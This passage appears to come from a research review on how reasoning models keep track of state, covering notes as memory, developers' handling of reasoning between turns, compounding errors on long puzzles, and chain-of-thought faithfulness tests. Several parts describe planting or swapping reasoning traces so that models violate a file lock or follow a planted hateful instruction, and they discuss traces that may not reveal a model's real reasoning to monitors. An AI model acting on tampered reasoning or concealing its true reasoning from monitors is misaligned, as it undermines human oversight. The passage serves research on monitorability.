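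The researchers also edited finished traces, reversing only the explicit statements about a file's lock. This changed the model's answers about the lock, but it changed whether the model moved the file in only one case. After one such edit, a Qwen3.5-9B trace contained the line "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the model left the file where it was. It seems to have acted on the plan rather than on the fact that was supposed to justify it. When the model could not do new reasoning, old notes that mentioned an action prevented more violations than notes that only gave a lock's state, though this difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B.

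Another possible explanation for part of the gap is that the table was outside text, placed where the model's own reasoning normally appears, if there is any. In their blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that models gave less weight to handwritten sentences than to ones they had generated. A model trained to act on such tables might do better with one.

### Acting on someone else's reasoning

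The most direct test gives the model a history and a reasoning trace that conflicts with it. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. They had the model reason about each history, then swapped the traces.

With its own reasoning, neither model ever moved the locked file. With the trace from the version where the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. The counts were almost the same when the file really was unlocked (45 and 41). So once the trace was in place, the history hardly affected whether the model moved the file, even though the correct state was still there to read.

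In a second set of pairs, a toggle had reversed the opening value, so the model had to work out the current one. Qwen3-8B's command depended on the trace here as well:

| Reasoning, Qwen3-8B (122 pairs) | Moved the file when locked | Moved the file when unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 |
| From the other version | 39 | 4 |

Without reasoning, the model mostly acted on the initial value and did the opposite of what it should have. Qwen3.5-9B behaved differently. Reasoning cut its moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 of 303, but it still moved the unlocked file just as rarely, and exchanging the traces changed little. It often checked the lock instead. The experiment shows that, for this model, reasoning prevented mistakes after a toggle, but not that it led to the right action.

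The commands' strong dependence on the trace makes the trace more useful to monitor, but it also means that a wrong or altered trace can lead directly to a violation. The evidence comes from only two small models, both from one developer, in an environment with four files. Turning reasoning on also gives the model more computation, and the dots rule out only the simplest version of the idea that this extra computation explains the results. The most important limit is that every fact stayed in the prompt, so the experiment could not show how much notes matter when they are the only record.

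### Notes written as events arrive

The idea of using generated text as memory is older than reasoning models. In *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues (2023) let a model interrupt its reading to write a note. If a program sets x to 5 and then adds 1, the model can insert "x = 6" before it reads the next line. They compared this to reading a book, since someone who has taken it in should not have to reason through all of it again for each new question.

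They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on programs of up to 100 statements and asked for a variable's final value. One version of the model answered directly, while another wrote all its steps after reading the whole program, as in Nye and colleagues' scratchpad.

| Method | Up to 100 statements | 101–200 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 44.6% | 24.4% |
| Steps after reading | 72.2% | 11.6% |
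| Notes while reading | 95.5% | 85.0% |

On the longer programs, the model did worse when it wrote its steps at the end than when it wrote none. One reason is that it had to copy out the whole program and find the right place for each intermediate value. When the model writes notes while reading the program, it needs only the previous value and the current line for each one, so updates are short and the latest note stays current as long as the model keeps writing them.

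The notes in the file-lock task became outdated because they came before the toggle, and without new reasoning the model never wrote a replacement. Lanchantin and colleagues' notes worked as memory because the model did a small computation at every change. But they had trained the model on correct notes placed in exactly the right spots, and nobody supplies such notes to an assistant at work. The closest equivalent today is reasoning between tool calls, which Anthropic's *Context windows* describes as a feature of most current Claude models. These models can think about each tool's result before they continue.

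### What developers keep between turns

Whether a model can reread its reasoning depends largely on its developer's software, which usually keeps the reasoning at least until the turn ends. A turn usually begins with a user's message and may include many tool calls. In the lock task, every observation arrived as a new user message, so the default settings of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 would have removed the reasoning after each command. In many commercial products, the same commands would be tool calls within a single turn, so the reasoning would usually be kept between them.

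The leading American developers have moved from discarding a model's reasoning between turns to keeping it. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 still described conversations in which each step's reasoning tokens are discarded. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* introduces a default that lets the model reuse its reasoning from all earlier turns, citing better quality and lower costs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the same feature for the newer family. The advice to customers is to keep all the reasoning if the task's goals and assumptions remain stable, and to limit it to the current turn if the earlier reasoning is no longer relevant. This fits the results on outdated notes quite well.

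Anthropic has made a similar change. *Understanding the context window*, an older Anthropic page, describes software that removes all thinking from previous turns. The software began keeping that thinking by default with Claude Opus 4.5 and, in the Sonnet line, with Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the newest models, including Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, keep earlier thinking in context whenever they can use it. But Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't read Fable 5.1's thinking, so if a customer switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 mid-conversation, the new answers don't draw on the earlier reasoning.

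Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* warns that dropping the thinking can make the model write significantly more tokens afterward. Qwen3-8B's traces also more than doubled in length when it could not read its old ones. The article also says that on Fable 5.2, customers can no longer change the text before a piece of thinking, a restriction meant to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. The restriction also prevents outsiders from repeating Mouseli and Moayedi's exchange of traces on that model, since the exchange requires attaching reasoning to a history other than the one that produced it.

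Google's Gemini 3 models return an encrypted form of their reasoning. Google's *Thought signatures* tells customers to send it back so that the model keeps its full context over several turns. The corresponding page for the Gemini API, *Thought Signatures*, shows that the software enforces this only for tool calls in the current turn.

Some Chinese developers decide whether a model's earlier reasoning stays in its context based on whether the model has used tools. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, reasoning from a turn without tool calls does not carry over to the next turn, but if a turn includes a tool call, the customer has to send its reasoning back in every later turn. Xiaomi has a similar rule for its MiMo models because, according to its *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products*, the model's context would otherwise be incomplete. These rules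 make sense if reasoning is more useful as memory in long tasks, as it was in the sixteen-turn episodes.

### Discarding the middle of a trace

A single trace can also become too long to keep in full. In a standard transformer, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the trace. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing most of a trace while the model is still writing it. The model keeps the prefix, which contains its instructions and the problem, and a window of the latest few thousand tokens. With a prefix of 100 tokens and a window of 4,096, it never has more than 4,196 tokens in memory, however long it reasons.

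Once a model has a result, it usually no longer needs the work that produced it. To evaluate $((42+84)\times 4)-5$, a model needs 126 for the next step but not the addition behind it. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, working on a competition problem, paid most attention to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. This is weak evidence by itself, partly because models tend to put spare attention on the first few tokens whatever they contain. The stronger evidence is that the model performed as well as before, without retraining, when the researchers removed the middle of the text. It also ran about three times faster, so it could write more steps in the same time, though the individual steps were no better. Reinforcement learning with this method allowed traces of more than 100,000 tokens.

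They also compared the method with three alternatives on the 2025 AIME, each with a 4,096-token window. When the window left out the prefix, accuracy soon stopped improving because the model lost the problem statement. Restarting from the last 256 tokens, or from a summary of at most 256 tokens written by the model, could work well but took longer to reach the same accuracy.

The *Fortune* article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) lists Prefix Sliding among the methods that can destroy some of a model's chain of thought. The model can lose the ability to reread part of its reasoning, but it still writes every token as text, so a developer could save the whole trace for a monitor to read.

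These results fit the finding that Qwen3-8B loses little when its old traces disappear, as long as it keeps reasoning. But the facts in a math problem all come at the start and don't change, whereas new facts arrive throughout a long task with tools. If the prefix contains the opening list of locks but the announcement of one toggle has dropped out of the window, a model that applies the counting rule to what remains will get that file's state wrong. Information can pass indirectly from older tokens to newer ones through the layers, but Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that in practice this reaches back only about one and a half windows, or some 6,000 tokens here. For anything older, the model must have written the current state down again, so the trace serves as its memory. The lock experiment does not test this case.

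The same problem arises in commercial systems when a conversation outgrows the context. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer compaction, which replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. Like any note, a summary can be out of date by the time the model uses it, or misleading from the start. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five AI assistants wrote memory notes after a chat on an everyday subject, such as organizing a garage, in which the user had made a passing remark. Between 78% and 100% of the notes, depending on the model, turned the remark into a lasting trait involving anxiety, numbers or forms. The researchers then measured how often later answers left out information that mattered for a decision, compared with answers based on notes from the same chat without the remark. Omissions rose clearly only for DeepSeek's model, by 8 percentage points. They rose by 3 to 4 points for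 the other four, which was at most borderline significant.

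## How tracking fails as problems and traces get longer

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, its mistakes are independent, and it never corrects one. It then completes $n$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^n$, so the length it can complete with a success rate of $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 69 steps for a model that gets 99% of its steps right and about 693 for one that gets 99.9% right. The two models would differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but the more accurate one can finish tasks about ten times as long at that success rate.

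Real models break these assumptions in two ways. One mistake can lead to others, for example when a model acts on an outdated note about a file's lock. A model can also notice a mistake and go back, as reasoning models often do. The formula is still a useful baseline for how much failure to expect on long tasks from occasional slips alone.

### Retrieval, updating and stamina

A model may fail at retrieval or updating, or it may be able to do both but still make a mistake when it has to repeat them hundreds of times in a row.

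*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) separates retrieval from updating by varying how many times the situation changes. In one of its three tasks, three people stand in a line and swap places up to ten times, and the model must say whether one is now to the left or right of another. With no swaps, the model only has to read the answer off the opening description. The table gives accuracy on this task, where guessing scores about 50%.

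| Model | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 54% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5, told to write its reasoning | 97% | 85% | 56% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 82% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B, told to write its reasoning | 96% | 86% | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, told to write its reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-3.5 could identify the opening positions, but its accuracy fell close to chance after a single swap, so its problem was updating them. When it wrote out its reasoning, it could track one swap but not two. Llama 3 70B remained fairly accurate through all ten swaps when it wrote out its reasoning. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o made almost no mistakes, so ten swaps are too few to test how long a current model can keep tracking accurately.

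### Carrying out a plan that is already given

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that tests little besides a model's ability to keep carrying out simple steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "drive" is 31 and "alone" is −14, the correct totals after those two words are 31 and 17. The model doesn't have to plan or know anything that is not in the prompt.

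The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models became less accurate as the task went on. If the error rate had been constant, Qwen3-32B's result would imply an accuracy of about 95% on every turn, which is clearly lower than its accuracy on the first.

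One possible reason is that the text was getting longer, and another is that it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied the share that were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect in this case. But every model made more mistakes as the researchers put more errors into the history, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since another error is a likely continuation of a text full of errors.

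Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their traces did not refer back to the earlier answers, so the models may have recalculated the total from scratch. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also tested only errors in earlier answers, not errors earlier in the same trace.

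Other remedies worked less well. Models without reasoning improved when they could see only the last few turns, but that is safe only if the task doesn't depend on earlier ones. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped slightly. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks soon filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

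AI agents may also repeat or build on their own mistakes in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated agent failures and judged that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They acknowledge that judging whether a step in such a task is correct is often subjective.

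### How many steps fit into one answer

In a second experiment, the model received many words at once and had to give only the final total. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, no model got beyond about six words, not even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. DeepSeek-R1, which is built on DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. The last column below applies the compounding formula with $s=0.8$.

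| Reasoning model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Error rate per step, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four were leading models in mid-2025, and any of them would score above 99% on a test of single steps. But the task is easier than most state tracking because a model can add the numbers in any order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with $2\times2$ matrix multiplication, where order matters. None of the models could multiply even two matrices looked up in the dictionary without writing out steps, but they could multiply considerably more when they did.

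These experiments test how models handle many steps more than how they handle long inputs. A hundred turns of one word and one number take up a tiny part of the context that commercial models accept, so near-perfect accuracy at turn 100 does not show that a model can find and combine facts scattered through hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A few months earlier, a group at Apple had drawn a much bleaker conclusion from failures on long puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests reasoning models on four puzzles whose size can vary:

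- **Tower of Hanoi**: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks this takes at least $2^N-1$ moves.
- **Checker Jumping**: swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping. With $N$ of each color this takes $(N+1)^2-1$ moves.
- **River Crossing**: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
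- **Blocks World**: rearrange stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point the reasoning traces got shorter, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. The researchers concluded that these models lack reasoning skills that generalize, and that the shrinking traces point to a basic limit.

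*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the design of the tests. Its most damaging objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models deliberately cut long lists of moves short. One model gave its reason for stopping as "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models almost always succeeded, although the number of trials was small.

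Output limits explain only part of the result. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows solutions for up to 12 disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also point out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the model could run out of space. The standard program for solving Tower of Hanoi is probably in the training data, so writing it shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out the steps.

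Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves are safe. So the number of moves is a poor predictor of difficulty across puzzles.

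### Why a sudden collapse can come from small errors

Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves in Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets every move right with probability 0.995 would solve the five-disk puzzle 86% of the time, seven disks 53%, eight disks 28%, nine disks 8% and ten disks less than 1%. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same. Sinha and colleagues therefore read Apple's results as failures of execution. The models began with the right plan and followed it for many moves, which also explains why giving them the plan did not help.

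However, a constant error rate does not fit all the evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. If mistakes were equally likely at every move, the first one should come at about the same point in both.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different account of how errors build up. They also found that the formula for independent errors fits poorly. In their model, attention is always slightly off, these small inaccuracies accumulate over the length $c$ of the task, and the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. For $q=2$, it reduces to

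$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. It stays high for a while and then drops faster than it would with a constant error rate. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula mostly fit very well but failed completely in one case. Because they chose $r$ and $q$ separately for each model and task, the good fit is stronger evidence against a sudden breakdown in reasoning than for their attention-based explanation.

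Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond some level of difficulty. They argue that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, whereas pattern matching would fail abruptly. But they also note that the compounding formula for Tower of Hanoi leads to a sharp collapse, so a model that applies the right method with occasional slips would fail abruptly too. Their results show that these newer models still have limits on such puzzles, but not whether pattern matching or accumulated slips cause the sharp drops.

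### Hard steps in newer models

Errors also cluster at particular steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave newer models the solution method for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time, with only the current board in the prompt. Error rates were close to zero on most moves, but GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time. The models mostly had trouble with different moves.

Voting can't repair a step that a model usually gets wrong. When the model's single-move answers disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, asks it for the next eight moves from both the current board and the previous one, then combines the results. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved the whole puzzle.

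| Checkers of each color | Moves | One move at a time, with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers but never with 15, which length can't explain. The likely reason is that the 15-checker puzzle contains a move that the model consistently gets wrong in isolation. Looking further ahead can expose the mistake, because a bad move leads to trouble a few moves later. The model was also much more likely to get later moves right if it got the first one right, the reverse of the effect that Sinha and colleagues found with errors.

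In Tower of Hanoi the error rate is low at every step, and there voting works extremely well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate call to a model for each move, discarded badly formatted or otherwise suspicious answers, and kept sampling until one answer was $k$ votes ahead. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

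$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

For $p=0.99$, the chance of completing all the moves is essentially zero without voting, about 34% with $k=3$ and about 99% with $k=4$. Fairly small models without reasoning were enough. But the researchers had already divided the task into steps, and software passed the position of the disks from one call to the next, so no model had to keep track of a million moves in its own text.

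Letting a model check its work can make up for a lack of reasoning in other puzzles too. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved 0.3% of logic puzzles in a single attempt and 30.0% when it could work step by step and check its progress. With extended thinking, it solved 27.3% and 33.3%.

Reasoning models can also get stuck repeating themselves. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, that had to solve an 18-disk Tower of Hanoi in which the number of moves for each disk was a Fibonacci number. The model kept repeating one sentence about what the rule meant. The puzzle has no solution. If the Fibonacci sequence starts with the largest disk, the second-largest may move only once but needs at least two moves. If it starts with the smallest, that disk may move only once, and no larger disk can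 be placed beneath it afterward. The loop is still a failure, because the model neither noticed that the puzzle was impossible nor stopped.

### The claimed limit of 19 to 31 steps

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, make the strongest claim about how far models can track a state. They argue that the design of today's transformers limits exact tracking to between 19 and 31 steps, depending on the model, and that beyond this a model has to hand the work to a tool. The limit is the depth at which accuracy falls to 50%. They assume that the error rate rises as the trace grows:

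$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $d$ is the number of steps so far, $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start, and $\gamma$ and $L_{\text{eff}}$ determine how fast it rises. For GPT-4o, they use $\epsilon_0 = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.15$ and $L_{\text{eff}} = 150$, which gives a limit of about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 0.02 it would be about 35.

Other evidence conflicts with treating this as a general limit. DeepSeek-R1 has a limit of 29 steps in Guo and colleagues' main puzzle, but it added up more than 100 numbers in Sinha and colleagues' task, at the stricter standard of 80% accuracy. GPT-5 added up 2,176. In both tasks, a single uncorrected error makes the result wrong. Running totals are simpler than rearrangements of 8 to 16 objects, which may account for some of the difference. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made more than 100 correct moves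 in Tower of Hanoi, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved river crossings of about 200.

Guo and colleagues' puzzle also requires more than tracking. The model has to find the shortest series of swaps that turns one arrangement into another, so it can fail by choosing a bad route even if it tracks every swap correctly. Guo and colleagues compare written reasoning with a tool that searches for this exact solution. Accuracy was 89.7% to 94.2% with the tool and 28.3% to 42.1% with written reasoning, but this gap includes the whole benefit of the model not having to search. They acknowledge that an exact solver gives an upper bound on what tools can contribute.

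The evidence that the limit comes from the architecture is thin. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 correct traces and gained only 3.2 percentage points. As they partly concede, the gain may have been small because the model and training set were small, rather than because of a limit in transformers. They also found that different models tended to fail on the same puzzles, and they take this as a sign of a shared design limit. But Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves in Checker Jumping mostly differed between models. Guo and colleagues' formula for how many states a transformer can distinguish gives about $2^{11{,}275}$ for GPT-4o, far more than the $2^{2{,}212}$ they calculate for 50 steps with 16 objects. The low limit thus comes from error rates measured in particular models, and training can change those rates. In theory, a transformer that writes out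 each new arrangement has no such limit, as in the five-cup example.

Guo and colleagues report similar limits, between 19 and 28 steps, for tasks taken from real software projects. By late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which surely involve more than 28 changes to files and variables. But these models work with tools, so they can reopen a file or run a test to check the project's current state instead of relying on what they wrote hours earlier. This fits the practical advice to use tools for long exact work, but it also means that success on day-long tasks is weak evidence of how many changes a model can track in its trace alone.

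## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model may write a long trace for a problem it could have solved without one, or reach its answer early and keep writing. To find out how much the trace matters, researchers change it and measure causal dependence, the degree to which the answer or action changes as a result.

An answer can depend heavily on the trace even if the trace doesn't describe the computation. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three open reasoning models 50 requests, such as listing the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each request had an expected item, in this case Einstein, which the models included more than 99% of the time. The researchers then planted a sentence in the trace about avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans, and similar sentences for the other lists. DeepSeek-R1 then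 included the expected item in 26% of its lists, and two Qwen3 models included it in about 8%. The planted sentences strongly affected the answers, but they didn't record anything the models had computed, because the researchers wrote them. A sentence that a model writes itself could also steer the answer without revealing why the model wrote it.

A trace can be accurate even when the answer depends little on it. A model could solve an easy problem in its activations and then write out the same steps. Tests that plant a hint and check whether the trace mentions it address the separate question of accuracy.

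### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced tests that researchers still use. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They changed these traces in four ways:

- They cut the trace after each sentence and made the model answer at once (early answering).
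- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had a model reword the beginning of the trace, again letting the original model continue.
- They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, known as filler tokens.

In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

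For early answering, let $m(x)$ be the share of cases in which the model gives its original answer after only a fraction $x$ of the trace. The score is the area over this curve:

$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \big(1 - m(x)\big)\,dx.$$

It is 0 if the trace never changes the answer. Lanham and colleagues calculated a similar score for added mistakes.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Early answering | Added mistakes |
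|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace mattered most in algebra and hardly at all in easy science questions. The logic benchmark shows that a trace can influence answers without improving them overall.

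Model size also affected how often reasoning changed a model's answer. On seven of the eight benchmarks, this happened more often with a 13-billion-parameter model than with a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, answers changed less often with larger models and, for every model, on easier sums, which suggests that models depend less on the written steps when they can already answer without them.

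The dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording hardly changed it. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the benefit came neither from the extra tokens alone nor from information hidden in the phrasing. However, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that filler tokens can match a chain of thought on certain tasks. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler text, such as a row of numbers, raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on math problems it had to answer with no reasoning.

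Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning. Their tests can rule out some ways a written chain of thought might be unfaithful, but cannot show that it is faithful.

### Forcing a model to continue from an error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how models respond to a single error in their written reasoning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In GSM8K's math word problems, they changed a number or an operator. In MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted a misleading sentence, such as one that confidently endorsed a wrong option. The model could ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows each model's ordinary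 accuracy and how often it followed the error.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy | Followed error | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Followed error | R1-distilled Qwen 7B: accuracy | Followed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 55.3% | 12.4% | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 65.5% | 20.2% | 16.8% |

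Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the benchmarks they found harder. But GSM8K was both the easiest benchmark for these two models and the only one with changed numbers, so Jia and Mu also tried both kinds of error on an easy and a hard arithmetic task with Gemma:

| Kind of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
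| Misleading sentence | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty mattered for both types of error. A regression on all 28,584 continuations attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and only 0.8% to error type. That split seems too lopsided, since error type makes a difference of 46 points in the hard task. Changed numbers also had much less effect in two other tasks from the same collection, true-or-false expressions (18.9%) and counting objects (16.2%). The results within MMLU are more convincing because the format and the types of error are the same throughout. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

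The third model, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, seldom followed errors, and its results don't correspond to its accuracy. Jia and Mu attribute this to a checking habit that the model acquired in reasoning training. However, they corrupted the solution that the model writes after thinking, so if the original thinking was still in the context, the model could have found the right answer there.

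It is also hard to tell ignoring an error from correcting it. A language model labeled most of the continuations. Among those that did not follow the error, the share it labeled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% when Jia and Mu varied its instructions. It was much easier to tell whether the tested model had followed the error, and two human annotators agreed on this in all 500 cases they read. However, automatic scoring had marked some correct BIG-Bench Hard answers as wrong. In a random sample, the annotators found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the trend remains but is less steep. All three tested models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

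Jia and Mu describe the trace as decorative on easy tasks, where the model gets the right answer despite the corrupted step. Their test doesn't establish this, because the model keeps writing after that step and can redo the work. It can recover from one bad step and still need the rest of its trace. Wei and colleagues found that written steps more than doubled some large models' solve rates on GSM8K, the benchmark where the trace looks most decorative in Jia and Mu's test.

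von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, show this recovery in progress. They changed the traces of nine open reasoning models in seven ways, for example by inserting a false mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered, at least on these problems, all of which every model had solved before. One model that came upon a passage about slavery in the middle of a number puzzle wrote that this had nothing to do with its problem and went back to work. Recovery took a lot of writing. After a Wikipedia paragraph, traces were on average more than three times as long as the originals.

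On math problems, rewording the trace so far generally did more harm than the other changes, unlike in Lanham and colleagues' experiment. On science and logic problems, inserting random characters or unrelated text did the most harm. The rewording removed phrases of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". These models normally express doubt in about 15% of their sentences, but after the rewording they did so in fewer than 8% and often stopped sooner. The phrases apparently help trigger the checks that catch mistakes.

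Von Recum and colleagues also had one model finish another's altered trace, starting about a third of the way through. The strongest model, QwQ-32B, solved 97% of the problems when it took over from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 99% when it continued its own trace. The small model solved about two thirds, whether the trace was its own or another model's. The ability of the model finishing the trace mattered far more than the quality of the steps already there.

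### Reaching an answer early

Another approach is to look for when the answer forms. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations for all the text so far, made the model answer immediately, and used another language model, the monitor, to identify from the text which option the first model had settled on, if any.

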